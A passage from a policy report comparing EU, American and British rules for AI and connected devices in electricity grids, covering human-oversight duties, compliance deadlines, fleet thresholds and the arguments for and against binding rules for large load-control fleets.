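Although the Commission supports its example by pointing out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, a missed warning can cause one. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. If operators rely on a warning system this way, its failure can be as dangerous as a wrong command.

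A virtual power plant's battery-trading program may count as AI, because the Omnibus includes search and optimisation in its list of AI technologies. Earning more from batteries is not a safety function, so the better argument for calling the program high-risk is that a fault could stop hundreds of megawatts at once and help cause a blackout.

The Commission might reject that argument. Its examples exclude software that forecasts grid imbalances because it considers the link to harm too indirect, even though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. A fleet controller has a more direct effect, since it changes the load itself. But its operator would also have to be a designated critical entity. EU law allows governments to designate aggregators, and each government judges how serious a disruption has to be.

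A home assistant doesn't manage the electricity supply, and a household isn't a critical entity, so Annex III of the AI Act doesn't apply. The assistant could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, but only if that product needs an independent assessment for health or safety reasons. Under the Omnibus, an assessment needed only because of radio interference doesn't count, so most smart speakers would not be high-risk. Families who use them have no duties under the Act, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows.

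### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can supervise it effectively while it runs. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

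Article 14 covers human overseers' authority much better than the time they have to use it. It sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't explicitly require a second source of information. A system could have a stop button and a trained operator who gets 18 seconds for each alarm. A regulator could object that this supervision isn't effective, but would have no numerical limit in the law to cite.

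The requirement for a safe state is more useful for battery fleets. Switching off every battery at once could disturb the grid, so a developer would have to provide a safer fallback, such as gradually returning the batteries to their stored schedules.

### Why the duties moved to December 2027

Developers and users of Annex III systems, including those in electricity supply, originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delays to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. More than 110 European businesses were among those that had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

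The delay will have effects beyond 2 December 2027, because systems already in use on that date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private utility could install an adviser in November 2027 and use it for 15 years without meeting those duties. A small software correction probably wouldn't end the exemption, but replacing the language model might. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

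National authorities will enforce these duties. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but excludes critical infrastructure. Authorities in different countries could therefore interpret the same definition differently for an agent sold across Europe.

### What binds American utilities

NERC's standards become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They cover matters such as operator training, protection equipment, emergency plans and the cybersecurity of control systems. They apply to the company responsible for the work, whether a person, a relay or an AI system carries it out.

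Federal law limits these standards to the bulk power system, which excludes local distribution. The main thresholds are a connection at 100 kV or more and a capacity above 20 MVA for one generator or 75 MVA for a whole plant. (An MVA is close to a megawatt for most generators.) NERC also had until May 2026 to register owners of smaller solar, wind and battery plants with a capacity of at least 20 MVA and a connection at 60 kV or more.

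A home battery is far below these limits. Sunrun's Californian batteries can each supply nearly 4 kW, about 1/5,000 of the 20 MVA threshold. Together they can supply 425 MW, and a single power station of that size would normally have to meet NERC's standards. FERC's Order 2222 requires regional markets to accept fleets as small as 100 kW, but it mainly governs market access.

The cybersecurity standards have a similar gap. They set stricter requirements for automatic emergency schemes that can disconnect 300 MW of demand under common control. An aggregator that can switch off 300 MW of air conditioners has similar power over the grid, but those requirements don't apply to its program because it is not an automatic emergency scheme.

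### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The main American document on AI in control systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, is voluntary. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published the document with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025.

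The guidance is stricter than the AI Act on one point, advising that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators on how to keep an AI failure from stopping the equipment. They recommend testing the AI system away from live equipment first and setting a performance level below which control returns to ordinary automation or to people. Operators should also train staff to check AI output against other sensors. Data should flow out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. Logs should record AI actions under a separate identity so investigators can tell them apart from actions by people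 and other machines.

Under the guidance, contracts should require vendors to explain which AI features a device contains and report signs that the AI can give bad advice. Operators should control when they turn those features on or off. A utility could make these recommendations binding on a supplier through its purchasing terms, but the guidance doesn't require it to. New York's order to list AI uses is binding, but it doesn't set a performance standard.

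### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products whether or not they contain AI. It covers home inverters, chargers, thermostats and smart speakers, along with cloud services that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work.

Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product. That period must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but smart locks, alarm systems and smart-home assistants need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer has followed recognised standards.

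The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and also cover products that people had already bought. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred, it must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72.

The 46 flaws that Forescout found in solar products would not have triggered these reports, because nobody was known to be exploiting them. The later duties would have required the manufacturers to fix them without delay. The law applies less clearly to the Deye shutdown, because an inverter could stop supplying a house without having a security flaw if the maker's own authorisation check worked as intended.

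### Britain's move towards licensing load controllers

The Energy Act 2023 gave British ministers powers to set rules for smart appliances and to require licences for companies that control them remotely. As of November 2025, the government was still preparing the licensing system, which the energy regulator Ofgem was due to run.

Rules for some devices were already in force. The 2021 charge-point regulations require car chargers to have security features and the random delay. Since April 2024, makers of most other connected consumer products have had to avoid shared default passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates.

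The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would go further by adding up the devices a company controls. A company able to control 300 MW or more would have to manage its cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Suppose a fleet consists of $N$ devices of power $p$. The American threshold applies roughly to $p$, while the British one applies to the total:

$$p > 20\ \text{MVA} \quad \text{(NERC, one generator)}, \qquad Np \geq 300\ \text{MW} \quad \text{(British bill)}$$

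About 43,000 car chargers of 7 kW would reach the British threshold. The threshold is a much better measure of a fleet's effect on the grid, but it still counts each company separately. Five companies with 290 MW each would stay below it. If they used the same cloud service and it failed, they could lose 1,450 MW together, slightly more than the 1,400 MW loss Britain's system operator currently has to cover.

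### Four questions for each regime

| Regime | Who is responsible? | What must they test? | Who can stop the system? | What must they report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk grid systems from December 2027 | The developer and the critical entity using the system | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; the developer assesses its own system | Trained staff | Serious incidents; within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
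| NERC standards | Registered grid companies | Protection equipment and recovery plans, among other things | System operators, who can order power stations and other grid companies to act | Serious cyber incidents within an hour of identifying them; other major events usually within a day |
| CISA and partners' guidance, voluntary | The infrastructure's owner or operator | The AI system, away from live equipment first | The operator, by returning to ordinary automation or manual control | Nothing compulsory |
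| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | The product's security | No general rule | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents, within 24 hours |
| British rules and the 2025 bill | Sellers and makers of devices; large load controllers under the bill | Chargers' compliance, including security; the bill focuses on managing cyber risk | The owner can override a charger's delay | Under the bill, serious incidents within 24 hours |

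The right to stop a system is weakest where a company controls devices in other people's homes. The European product-security rules could make an attack on a thermostat less likely, but they don't give its owner the right to override an aggregator's event. In Texas and Colorado, that right depended on the program's terms.

The AI Act's reporting rule may also leave useful warnings unreported. Suppose a software fault stops half a battery fleet for ten minutes, and spare generation covers the loss. Because nobody is hurt and the disruption is reversible, the operator may have nothing to report. Yet the same fault could cause a blackout on a hotter day. Investigators in Spain recommended examining unexpected trips on ordinary days for the same reason.

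None of these laws or standards requires a general test of how different companies' controllers behave together. NERC's planning standards require simulations of the bulk grid, but planners may know little about the software in home devices. In the earlier street example, all four inverters could have passed the same product test and still made the voltage swing when they ran together.

### The case for and against more rules

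The industry's first argument is that delay costs money. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of congestion on American transmission lines at more than $20 billion a year. Software that adjusts a line's limit to the weather could let utilities use more of their existing capacity. If approval takes two extra years, customers pay for the congestion in the meantime.

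Companies can also argue that regulators would be writing rules for systems that barely exist. CSIS cites an international survey in which only 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations, such as forecasting demand. Operators preferred to keep AI in an advisory role. Detailed rules based on today's products might not suit the next ones, and Europe's delayed standards show that lawmakers can set duties before companies know how to meet them.

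Overlapping rules add cost without always adding safety. Under the Omnibus, which was a response to this complaint, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count, under certain conditions, as proof that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

Unclear rules can also slow adoption. The US government's AI Action Plan, which CSIS quotes, attributes slow adoption to complicated regulation, distrust and a lack of clear governance standards. CSIS therefore wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to adapt its voluntary AI framework to uses such as load forecasting and fault detection. With a shared test, utilities would not each have to invent their own, and a small supplier could show that its product works without relying on its reputation.

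The stronger argument for binding rules is that a fleet's failure can harm people other than its owner. A household with no battery can lose power because an aggregator skipped a security measure. Voluntary good practice has also failed on steps as simple as changing the factory passwords at the Polish wind and solar farms.

A small set of duties for large fleets would answer much of the industry's objection. Regulators could apply them when one company, or one shared cloud service, can shift more than a set number of megawatts. The operator would have to limit how fast the fleet's power can change, test what happens when the connection fails, and report large unexplained changes even if no customer loses power. These duties would fall on a few companies instead of thousands of households, and would be the same whether a language model, an optimiser or a fixed timer controls the fleet.
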